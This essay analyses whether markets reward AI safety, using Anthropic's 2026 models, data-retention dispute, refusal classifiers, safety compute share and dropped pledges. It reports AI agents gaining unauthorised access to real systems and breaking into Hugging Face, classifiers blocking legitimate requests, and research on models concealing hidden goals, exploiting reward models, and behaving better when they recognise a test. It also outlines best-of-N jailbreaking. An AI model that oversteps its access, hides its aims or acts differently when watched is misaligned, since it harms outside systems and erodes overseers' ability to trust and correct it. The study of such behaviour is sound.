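Customers can check for hallucinations more easily than for any other safety problem, so fewer hallucinations should be the first safety improvement that sells. Fortune reported that most businesses would pay more for even a slight advantage in accuracy on essential tasks. But a law firm that pays for a more accurate model may want better legal work, and it would then buy from whichever developer had the most capable model, regardless of how careful that developer was.

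Anthropic's products offer a rough test of how much customers will pay to avoid hallucinations, because they share a brand. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, its most powerful model on general sale. It followed with the cheaper Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Opus 5 hallucinates more than Fable 5 and is worse at recalling facts, but still calls it a welcome update for most developers' purposes.

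Businesses mostly did not pay for the better model. The payments company Ramp tracks spending at 70,000 companies. More than two months after Fable 5's release, the model had levelled off at about 11% of their spending on Anthropic's products, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Priciest AI Model Struggles for Adoption as Cheaper Rivals Gain Ground*, which relays a Financial Times report. Since Fable was also Anthropic's most expensive model, it probably accounted for an even smaller share of use. Analysts and investors mainly blamed the price, and said older models could handle most everyday tasks. Miles Clements of Accel, a venture capital firm with close to $1 billion in Anthropic, said that "most people don't need to operate at the frontier".

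The test is rough because Fable 5 had other drawbacks. It blocked some legitimate requests, Anthropic kept records of what customers typed into it, and nobody could buy it for part of June. Even so, many businesses evidently found the cheaper models accurate enough. For routine office work, though surely not for medicine or law, the risk of hallucinations may be becoming too small for customers to pay much to reduce it further, like the risk of a plane crash in Savage's example.

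Business buyers worry a lot about cost. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). In the same article, the technology executive Matt Rogers called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". He was thinking partly of free models that anyone can download and run. The original developers of such models could not easily add the cost of safety research to the price.

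Large customers mostly cite Claude's abilities when they explain why they chose it. The design company Figma picked it for a tool that turns typed instructions into working apps, because its code was consistently impressive, and kept using OpenAI and Google models for other features. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, moved some of its office software to Claude because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. The drugmaker Novo Nordisk tried many models and built a system around Claude that cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes. Fortune's article has a section headed "Safety leads to sales", but it attributes Claude's success with business customers largely to better performance than its rivals on tasks those customers care about.

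Anthropic's prospectus supports the second explanation. The company told investors that new models drive usage and revenue. Wang and Soni reported that it also described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. The New Republic quotes its warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A prospectus has to list risks, so some warnings are normal. Still, if customers chose Claude mainly for its safety, falling slightly behind in capability would be a smaller worry.

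Consumers do not seem to favor the model that best protects strangers, either. The New Republic describes a March 2026 report in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested whether ten chatbots would help users plan violent attacks. Claude was one of two that consistently refused, and the only one that tried to talk the user out of the attack. A few months earlier, according to Fortune, Claude had tens of millions of individual users, while OpenAI had 800 million a week. This gap doesn't prove that consumers would ignore a safety comparison, because ChatGPT had a long head start and probably few of its users had seen one.

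### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 Anthropic publicly refused a very large customer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that the Trump administration wanted the company to remove guardrails from its models, and that the Pentagon named it a supply-chain risk when it refused. In February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it might lose material revenue as a result.

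The dispute could have made Anthropic look more principled without changing Claude's quality, so a rise in sales afterwards might mean that buyers were rewarding safety. In April, after the dispute began, Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to Ramp data cited by Axios. But Anthropic had been gaining on OpenAI among businesses since at least the previous summer, so it might have taken the lead in April even without the dispute.

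Consumers' motives would be harder to determine, even if Claude's downloads rose and ChatGPT's subscriptions fell in the same week. Someone who installed Claude that week might have admired its guardrails, disliked the president, objected to military surveillance or wanted to try an app that was in the news. Installing a free app also takes little commitment, so new subscribers still paying six months later would be much better evidence that the dispute had won Anthropic customers. One could check whether the president's supporters had switched too, to learn whether these customers were rewarding safety or politics.

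The US government used its buying power against Anthropic's safeguards. A government should be the ideal buyer of catastrophic-risk protection, because it answers for a whole population and not just for its own losses. In June, four months after the government punished Anthropic for limiting what its models would do, the Department of Commerce put export restrictions on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply, and the government approved Fable's return on 1 July. The government took the danger from other users seriously when it acted as a regulator, but didn't want limits on its own use as a customer.

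### Thirty days of customer data

Anthropic's most unpopular safeguard in 2026 was its rule of storing all prompts and answers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. The rule overrode the contracts many businesses had for zero data retention, under which a developer keeps no record of either.

The purpose was to catch misuse that no single request reveals. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one about remote access or which security tools can detect an intruder. Each question could come from an honest engineer, but together they may be preparation for an attack. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker rewords a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through.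 A safety system that deletes each request after checking it would check each version as if it were unrelated to the others. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that criminals sometimes work through the stolen login of an innocent business, which is hard to notice without knowing how that business normally uses the model.

Customers objected because the data retention rule put their secrets at risk. Banks, hospitals and law firms have legal duties to control who holds their data. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the new models. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 at all. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests for AI, also declined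 because it did not want to expose its secret questions.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called retaining customers' data essential but warned that it would be unpopular and could damage the business, "especially if competitors do not follow". Competitors did not follow, and on 19 August OpenAI announced that it was testing a way to detect misuse across many requests without keeping customers' data. Within two weeks Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

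OpenAI's announcement can't have been the only reason for Anthropic's change, because news of Anthropic's plan leaked one day later. Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including security chiefs from the largest American banks, which must have taken longer than a day. Its customers had probably forced the change already, though they may well have had more influence because they could threaten to leave for OpenAI.

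The new system still keeps the records for 30 days, but the customer can store them in its own cloud account and encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans them for activity such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and alerts the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't see the data behind it, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, which reported in November that an early version was reaching customers. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider for storage.

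One can read this as a market success. Anthropic says the customers mostly accepted that monitoring was useful, and their complaints led to a design that protects their secrets and may still catch attackers. Without those complaints, Anthropic might have kept a clumsier safeguard that drove its most careful customers to other models.

But outsiders lost some protection. Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with no retention, only weeks after calling retention essential. Its help page on the policy, *Covered Models*, still listed this option in late November. Filters that check each request as it arrives stayed on, but they can't do what Anthropic had wanted the records for.

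The finished system also relies on customers to investigate themselves. A bank has a strong reason to act on an alert that a thief is using its login, but less reason to look hard for an employee whose misuse would hurt only strangers. A company planning something illegal would not report itself. Outsiders also could not easily check that the monitoring works. When the two developers announced their systems, neither had published an independent audit or explained how its software would read data that its staff could not read.

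These customers cared about safety, since privacy is a kind of product safety, but they were willing to give up some protection of other people to keep their own data safe. Buyers of heavy vehicles make a similar trade.

The rule's cost to Anthropic is uncertain. The blogger thezvi points to a discussion of the problem in the prospectus and counts the rule among several reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic didn't apply the rule to Opus 5, so a bank that turned down Fable could still buy another Claude model. Some of the lost Fable sales therefore went to other Anthropic models, and the net loss was probably smaller than the complaints suggest.

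### Refusals and restricted models

Fable 5 also annoyed customers by restricting its answers on dangerous subjects. Separate AI systems called classifiers scan each prompt for topics such as cyberattacks or risky chemistry and biology, and send any they flag to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. That average hides differences between users, since a biologist or a security tester might trigger the classifiers every day while an accountant might never do so.

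Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different developers' models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. His comment appeared in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), about the September launch of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the classifiers now interfered 85% less often with harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology, and about 60% less often per session in cybersecurity when people used the company's coding tool.

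Some of this was an improvement for everybody, because the classifier stopped mistaking patients' questions for terrorists', and customers' annoyance gives developers a commercial reason to make such fixes. But part of the drop for cybersecurity requests came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for weaknesses in software, which Fable 5 was not, though it still may not write code to exploit them. Finding weaknesses helps both the defenders who fix them and the attackers who use them. The change may have been right, since Anthropic had outside organisations test the new safeguards and reported no critical jailbreak. Customers would have welcomed it even if it was wrong, because they benefit from a looser rule and others would bear most of the harm if it proved too loose.

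Anthropic kept some of its restrictions. It released Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, only to vetted organisations, all of them American at first. That week OpenAI said it would initially limit the most powerful cyber features of its coming Astra model to trusted testers, and warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Customers who resented one developer's limits on cyber features would have found similar limits at the other. On data retention, however, OpenAI offered an alternative. Buyers can take their business elsewhere over a safeguard only if another developer sells a comparable model without it, so developers have a commercial reason to adopt the strictest safeguards together.

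Withholding a model may even increase a developer's sales. When Anthropic declined to release Mythos to the public in April, Fortune (2026) called this an unusual stance for a company preparing to sell shares, but one that could benefit the company in the long run. Some customers may have admired the restraint, while others probably concluded that a model too dangerous to sell must be extremely good and wanted whatever Anthropic would sell them instead. Purchases by either group would raise Anthropic's revenue, but only the first group would be rewarding safety.

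### After the July break-ins

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped an OpenAI test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. If customers punish unsafe developers, these incidents gave them an opportunity to do so.

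Anthropic's growth did slow down. International Business Times reports that its July revenue was equivalent to $65 billion a year, up from $47 billion in May, a rise of 38% in two months. Thezvi gives its revenue for the whole third quarter, July to September, as $16.8 billion. If July brought in a twelfth of $65 billion, or about $5.4 billion, then August and September averaged

*($16.8 billion − $5.4 billion) ÷ 2 = $5.7 billion,*

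which is only about 5% more than July. Growth nearly stopped just after the disclosure.

The break-ins are a poor explanation for this. The $65 billion may describe the pace at the end of July rather than the whole month, in which case revenue grew faster afterwards than this sum suggests. Thezvi mainly points to the products. He says people disliked several recent Opus models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and Fable had trouble with data retention. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer quarter, but he doesn't list the break-ins as a cause. He says Anthropic struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI, whose own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Customers leaving Anthropic over its break-ins were unlikely to choose OpenAI as the safe alternative.

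Rapid growth can also hide revenue lost because of an incident. Suppose the whole market grows by 40% in a quarter, and an incident leaves one developer's revenue 10% lower than it would otherwise have been. Its revenue still rises by 26% (1.4 × 0.9 = 1.26), so the incident appears to have done no harm. Measuring the loss would require an estimate of the developer's revenue without the incident, like Borenstein and Zimmerman's estimates of airline traffic. But Anthropic's revenue had grown nearly sevenfold since January, and any forecast of it could easily be wrong by more than 10%.

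The usual remedy is to compare the company with similar ones that had no accident, which removes the growth they all share. Here the two obvious companies to compare had incidents within weeks of each other. A third developer might have gained their customers or lost some of its own to a general fear of AI agents, as other airlines did after crashes in Taiwan. A few big contracts could also outweigh all other changes in revenue, since two customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's, according to The New Republic. Records of individual customers would be more useful. If customers who had read about the break-ins cut their spending more than similar customers who had not, that would be fairly good evidence of a penalty.

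Even perfect data might show no penalty from Anthropic's customers, because most of the harm fell on outsiders and customers could go on using Claude as before. A failure that leaked customers' own files would be a better test of whether they punish carelessness, but we would learn less from it about whether they would pay to protect other people.

A month after disclosing the incidents, Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and said it was trying to address customer complaints about price, data retention and safeguards that blocked harmless work. The complaints were all about things that made Claude more expensive or harder to use. The list comes from a sales announcement, so it may omit worries that customers raised in private. In the talks about data storage, for example, businesses also asked for help monitoring their AI agents. They would want this mainly to protect themselves, but if a bank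 catches an agent misbehaving inside its own network, the agent is also less likely to break into someone else's.

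## What developers' safety money pays for

Anthropic can spend part of its income from Claude on preventing catastrophes, whatever customers' reasons for buying it. How much it spends depends largely on how it divides its computing power, or compute, which researchers and customers both need. The safety compute share is the part of a developer's research compute that goes to safety work.

### How large the safety budget is

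Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, proposes three ways for outsiders to follow AI development, including how a company divides its compute. In the sample week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of safety work. Alignment research tries to make models pursue what people intend, interpretability research studies their internal workings, and evaluations test what they can and will do. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic called the figure conservative because it counted work that contributed equally to safety and capability as capability work.

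News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni and Infobae describe it as safety's share of the research that AI agents carried out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the agents' share of all research compute. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that 6 to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. Soni's reading is the most likely and also explains Ghaffary's range, although "monitoring" is too narrow for a category that includes interpretability. The figure for Anthropic's research as a whole is therefore 6%.

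One week is a short sample. If a large training run had begun on 14 July, the safety share would have fallen even if safety researchers had done the same work. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the estimate also relies on best-effort labels. Because safety research usually needs less compute than training a very large model, the share may understate the effort that goes into it.

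Counting safety staff avoids that last problem. Glass.ai, a company that collects business data from the web, found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four developers, or about 3%. The companies objected to the count. Any such count depends on who qualifies as safety staff, since an engineer who makes a chatbot's refusals more accurate could reasonably be included or left out.

Publications are another rough guide. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* finds that safety's share of Anthropic's published output has fallen steadily, and concludes that the company owes its reputation for safety mostly to the period around 2023. It notes that the staff behind products such as Claude Code may simply have begun to publish more. The analysis also weights every publication equally, regardless of importance. Anthropic has grown so fast that the amount of safety research it does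 could have increased even as the share fell.

The amount of money can be estimated roughly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. The research share is unknown. In the first half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, serving paying customers took at most 27% of the compute bill, and free users took an estimated 7% at most. That left at least 66% for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Some of that internal use may be ordinary office work, so the research share could be lower, and the table includes 50% as a cautious guess. Each row multiplies $40 billion by the research share and then by 6%. It compares the result with annual revenue of $67 billion, which is four times Anthropic's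 third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion.

| Research share of compute | Safety compute per year | As a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.2 billion | 1.8% |
| 66% | $1.6 billion | 2.4% |
| 73% | $1.8 billion | 2.6% |

These sums leave out salaries and assume that the week in July was typical, but they still show that safety compute is a small part of Anthropic's budget. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, a proposal Gan cites. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that share, though compute is only one part of a research budget.

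But the sum is very large by the standards of a few years ago. Anthropic's whole compute bill in 2023 was $433 million, so it now spends about three or four times as much on safety compute alone. Sales and investment paid for that growth. This is good evidence that a commercially successful developer can fund much more safety research than a small one, but not that safety branding brought in the money.

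One can estimate what branding might contribute by following a dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent about 60 cents on compute for each dollar it took in that quarter. If two-thirds of this compute went to research and 6% of that to safety, then

*$1 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.06 = 2.4 cents*

went to safety compute. Suppose that a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, or $6.7 billion a year, came from customers who would have gone elsewhere if they had thought Claude less safe. At the same rates, about $160 million of it would reach safety compute each year. The rest of the $1.6 billion would come from customers who bought Claude for other reasons, and from investors. A company could direct a larger part of its extra income to safety than of its ordinary income, but nothing in Anthropic's published figures suggests that it does.

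### What the work is

Anthropic's 6% figure does not separate product safety from catastrophic-risk research. A category such as evaluations could include a good deal of both, though individual projects are easier to classify as one or the other.

OpenAI's research on hallucinations is mainly product safety. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues traced part of the problem to how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a model never loses by guessing. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than a certain fraction *t* sure, and taking off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can then expect

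*p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)*

points from answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, for example, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should admit that it doesn't know.

OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right but only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer about half of the questions. Most lawyers would prefer the newer model, but a ranking that counts only right answers would put the older one first. Developers who compete in such rankings have the same reason carmakers had to design their products for a bad test.

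Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, is overlapping research. The team wrote a plain-language list of what users may and may not ask about, allowing ordinary chemistry, for instance, but not chemical weapons. A model used the list to generate many example prompts and answers, and the team used these to train two classifiers. One checks what the user types, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. In a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

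A developer can rewrite the list to block whatever a customer wants blocked, so the method has commercial uses. But Anthropic aimed it mainly at weapons-related content, and outsiders it invited spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version. A bank that wants a polite chatbot doesn't need that much testing, and the method's extra compute makes each of the bank's requests more expensive to serve.

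Some research has no evident buyer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a bad goal to see whether others could discover it. They trained the model on invented documents describing 52 errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to exploit such errors, including some that never came up in its training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams who did not know about the goal then investigated the model. The three that could study its internal workings and training data found the goal, and the one that could only converse with it did not.

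This experiment resembles the one Hubinger was planning in 2023, and it gives a practical reason to let inspectors see more than customers can. Today's customers have little use for the result. A government or an outside evaluator might one day pay for such inspections, but Anthropic paid for the research before that market existed.

Research of this kind can be cheap. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 project in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an open-ended AI safety problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings in a common forum. In a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in compute, they closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for a week. Anthropic set the problem and reported the result itself, and AI agents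 are better suited to problems with a clear score than to most research.

Even so, $1.2 billion would pay for the compute of more than 60,000 such projects, so a rich developer can afford a lot of catastrophic-risk research without any customer's support. The free-rider problem matters more for experiments on the largest models and for the decision not to train or release one, because these cost much more.

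### Whether good behaviour carries over

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is probably the best argument that safety research and product development overlap, because safety researchers and customers both wanted a model that does what people mean. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), partly for safety reasons. It was meant for tasks whose goal people can recognise but cannot easily write down. By 2022 OpenAI was using it to make its GPT-3 models follow instructions. Testers preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI then used the method to train ChatGPT.

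Commercial demand has kept improvements to such methods funded ever since. A model that ignores its instructions is useless to a bank and could be dangerous if it controlled something important, so work on making models follow instructions plausibly helps with both problems. If commercial work and catastrophic-risk work overlap as much as this example suggests, the 6% figure also understates what Anthropic spends on reducing catastrophic risk, because the company counts work as capability work when it helps safety and capability equally.

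However, customers pay for good behaviour in the situations they encounter. If a model handles a million ordinary requests without a serious failure, one can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about three in a million requests of the same kind. But customers can't tell from this record how the model would behave in a situation that didn't occur among the million, such as a chance to copy itself to an outside server.

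Failures can also be rare per action but still numerous in total. According to Soni, in August 2026 Anthropic screened more than a billion decisions by its own research and engineering agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. Most of these may have been harmless, and Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to stop agents from damaging its own systems. But a customer making a few thousand requests a month could easily never see such a case, and so would have no reason to pay for better monitoring.

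Experiments give some support to each side. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, taught models to consult written rules against deception before acting, then tested them in situations unlike the training. The training cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly, for example by withholding or distorting information, from 13% to 0.4%. Good behaviour can evidently carry over to new situations. But the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition made them behave better, so the improvement outside tests was probably smaller.

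The July 2026 break-ins are a worse sign. Claude models that customers found reliable gained unauthorised access to real systems during badly configured tests. Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, in a list of criticisms reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the company later backed away from that explanation. Even if the explanation was right, setup mistakes are common, and a model that is safe only when nobody makes one is not safe enough for important work.

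The overlap is therefore greatest for dangers that resemble everyday failures, such as an agent exceeding its instructions. There is least overlap when a model behaves well until it has an unusual opportunity to misbehave, because no amount of ordinary use would reveal the problem. Researchers can study that danger only by creating the opportunity, as Schoen and Marks did, and customers have little reason to ask for this.

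### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Some safety research is cheap, so expensive commitments are a better test of what developers will give up and why. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged that over four years it would use 20% of the compute it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team that was to use it.

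OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute was smaller than it sounds, because it applied only to the compute the company had secured by 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows threefold each year. If its compute had grown at the same rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been about 7% of the total a year later and less than 1% after three years. The share may have fallen more slowly at first, since secured compute can include chips that have yet to arrive. But a developer that wants its safety research to keep up with its models has to promise a share of future compute.

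OpenAI appears not to have kept even this smaller promise. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20%.

Customer demand is a weak explanation for the pledge, because few ChatGPT buyers in 2023 were asking for research on superintelligence. The researchers' beliefs explain it better, and the pledge may also have helped OpenAI recruit people who shared them. Expected regulation could have contributed, since Congress had begun to consider rules for AI and Sam Altman had testified there in May. Breaking the pledge did not visibly hurt OpenAI's business, as ChatGPT kept gaining users, most of whom had probably never heard of the pledge. If customers had been paying for the research, OpenAI would have had a commercial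 reason to protect the team when its founders' support weakened.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's pledge was potentially much more expensive. In early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to stop developing more capable models if it could not make them adequately safe. Dario Amodei hoped the policy would start a "race to the top". Version 3 removed the promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

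Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and says the change broke promises many people had relied on. The policy does require Anthropic to do some things the public can check, such as publish a risk report every three to six months and keep an up-to-date plan for its safety work. Anthropic's chief executive, board and trust, among others, can also veto large advances in capability. But Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so outsiders have to trust its judgment.

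Anthropic could reasonably argue that a pause by one careful developer would achieve little if less careful rivals carried on, and might leave them in the lead. The same reasoning explains why catastrophic-risk research is a public good. In making this argument, the company would also admit that the market will not cover the cost of a pause. If customers rewarded Anthropic enough for stopping when its models became too dangerous, it could keep the promise whatever its rivals did.

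Customers don't seem to have punished the change. Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers two months later. The Pentagon dispute was in the news over the same period and may have hidden any penalty by making Anthropic look more principled. But a company that relied on safety branding to win customers would be taking a strange risk by giving up its best-known safety promise, unless it thought few customers knew of the promise or that they cared more about having the best model. Some of the company's own staff had probably relied on the promise too, but any objections they raised did not prevent the change.

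### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic announced that it would delay training by six weeks and reassign staff. The decision shows that a developer may delay training even when no rule requires it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). At that speed, a six-week delay in all its work would set Anthropic back as much as a three-month delay would have before. The actual loss was probably smaller, since researchers can prepare experiments and improve their methods while they wait for a training run.

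The immediate loss of revenue may have been small too. The prospectus, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, says that "customer demand exceeds available compute", so if the delay freed chips that could serve customers, Anthropic could have sold their time at once. The danger for its business was that a rival would release a better model first.

Several motives could explain the decision, and the founders' beliefs fit the timing well. On 12 September, Dario Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. On 5 November, Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, wrote that many of METR's findings matched his own. He promised that the coming weeks would bring a report on how fast AI was progressing inside Anthropic and new steps to strengthen the company's safety and security.

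Staff pressure is harder to rule out, because employees often share the founders' beliefs. Ghaffary reports that an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned publicly in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A company competing for scarce researchers has to worry about losing more of them. Safety branding may therefore pay for itself partly by attracting staff, even if it attracts few customers. This commercial motive for catastrophic-risk research would not depend on buyers, but it would last only as long as the researchers who care about such work were hard to replace.

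Fear of new federal rules is a weaker explanation. President Trump had dismissed the risks as "a hoax" in September and rejected new regulation. Gan notes that the White House accord six AI and chip companies signed later that month sets no amount of compute for safety research. But Anthropic was trying to shape a federal law and had shared a draft bill with Congress. A sacrifice of its own would have made its arguments for such a law more credible.

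Customer demand is the weakest explanation. The complaints Anthropic had promised to address were about price, data retention and unnecessary refusals, and customers wanted more of its models. They might have welcomed a delay that made agents less likely to damage their systems, but nothing suggests they asked for one.

Motives are hard to establish even when a company clearly gives something up. When Calvin criticised Anthropic, Amodei replied by listing the company's sacrifices, including strict filters on biology questions, the delay to Mythos, the clash with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Thezvi agrees that the company gave up a lot, but thinks it had little alternative in several cases. Amodei acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each choice. A company can also make real sacrifices for safety while spending far more on the capabilities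 that make them necessary. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's large spending on faster AI research and its deals for $500 billion in compute.

### Who would give up the compute

Safety research can get a larger share of compute only if customers or capability research get a smaller one. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to compare these two options. He took the timeline and the risk from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating computer programming to surpassing top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans lose control of it. At the start, the developer gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

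Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later danger. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no extra compute, for example because the developer learns from models already in use, and that the other half rises with the square root of the safety share:

*speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)*

Nearly tripling the safety share, from 5% to 14.8%, therefore speeds up learning by only 36%. If customers give up that compute, they lose 11.5% of the service's value over the 18 months. In return, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. It falls to 51% if the developer does more of the safety work early, because early knowledge protects people for longer and customers lose less while the models are still weak. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

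Taking the compute from capability research instead delays better models, which is a loss for customers but gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous capability appears. The world is also exposed to each model for longer, which cancels part of this benefit. Halving the compute for capability research postpones the end of the period by only about four months, because the speed of the research depends on the square root of the compute it uses and the total supply of compute keeps growing.

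Whether it is better to take compute from customers or from capability research depends mainly on what happens to the research chips after the race. If all of them can serve customers immediately, delaying the end of the race postpones a large improvement in service, so it is better to take compute from customers earlier. If the chips are unsuited to serving customers, delay does much less harm, and some compute should come from capability research too. Under Gan's assumptions, the answer changes when customers end up with 63.5% of all compute.

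The answer also depends on research's initial share of compute. In Gan's model, once capability research takes more than 64% of compute, slowing it is the cheaper choice whatever happens afterwards. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that the company should take extra safety compute from capability research. But the 73% includes free users. Tom's Hardware estimates at least 66% without them, and that figure still includes the company's internal use of Claude, so the research share could be above or below 64%.

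Other assumptions could reverse the result. If the speed of research depended almost entirely on compute, slowing it would cause longer delays, and taking compute from customers would do less harm even if they could never use the freed chips. If the benefit to customers fell steeply with each extra unit of compute, taking it from them would do more harm, and it should come from capability research instead. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses top experts, and he chose the productivity of safety research to match a judgment that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. The exact percentages depend on those judgments and are not forecasts.

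In Gan's model, customers don't choose whether to accept worse service for more safety research, because a regulator decides how the developer divides its compute. The model has only one developer and no prices. In a real market, a customer whose service became 11.5% worse could move to a rival that still devoted 5% to safety, and keep nearly the same protection from catastrophe. If its assumptions are right, the model therefore supports requiring customers to contribute, but it is no reason to expect them to do so voluntarily.

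It also identifies a source of money other than safety branding. Anthropic already reserves compute for research that it could sell to customers instead, and Gan infers that the company values the research more than the revenue. Moving one percentage point of its total compute from capability to safety would be worth about $400 million a year and would raise its safety compute by roughly a quarter to a third. That is more than twice the $160 million that would come from the hypothetical tenth of revenue. Customers would not have to pay more, but Anthropic's models would improve a little more slowly.

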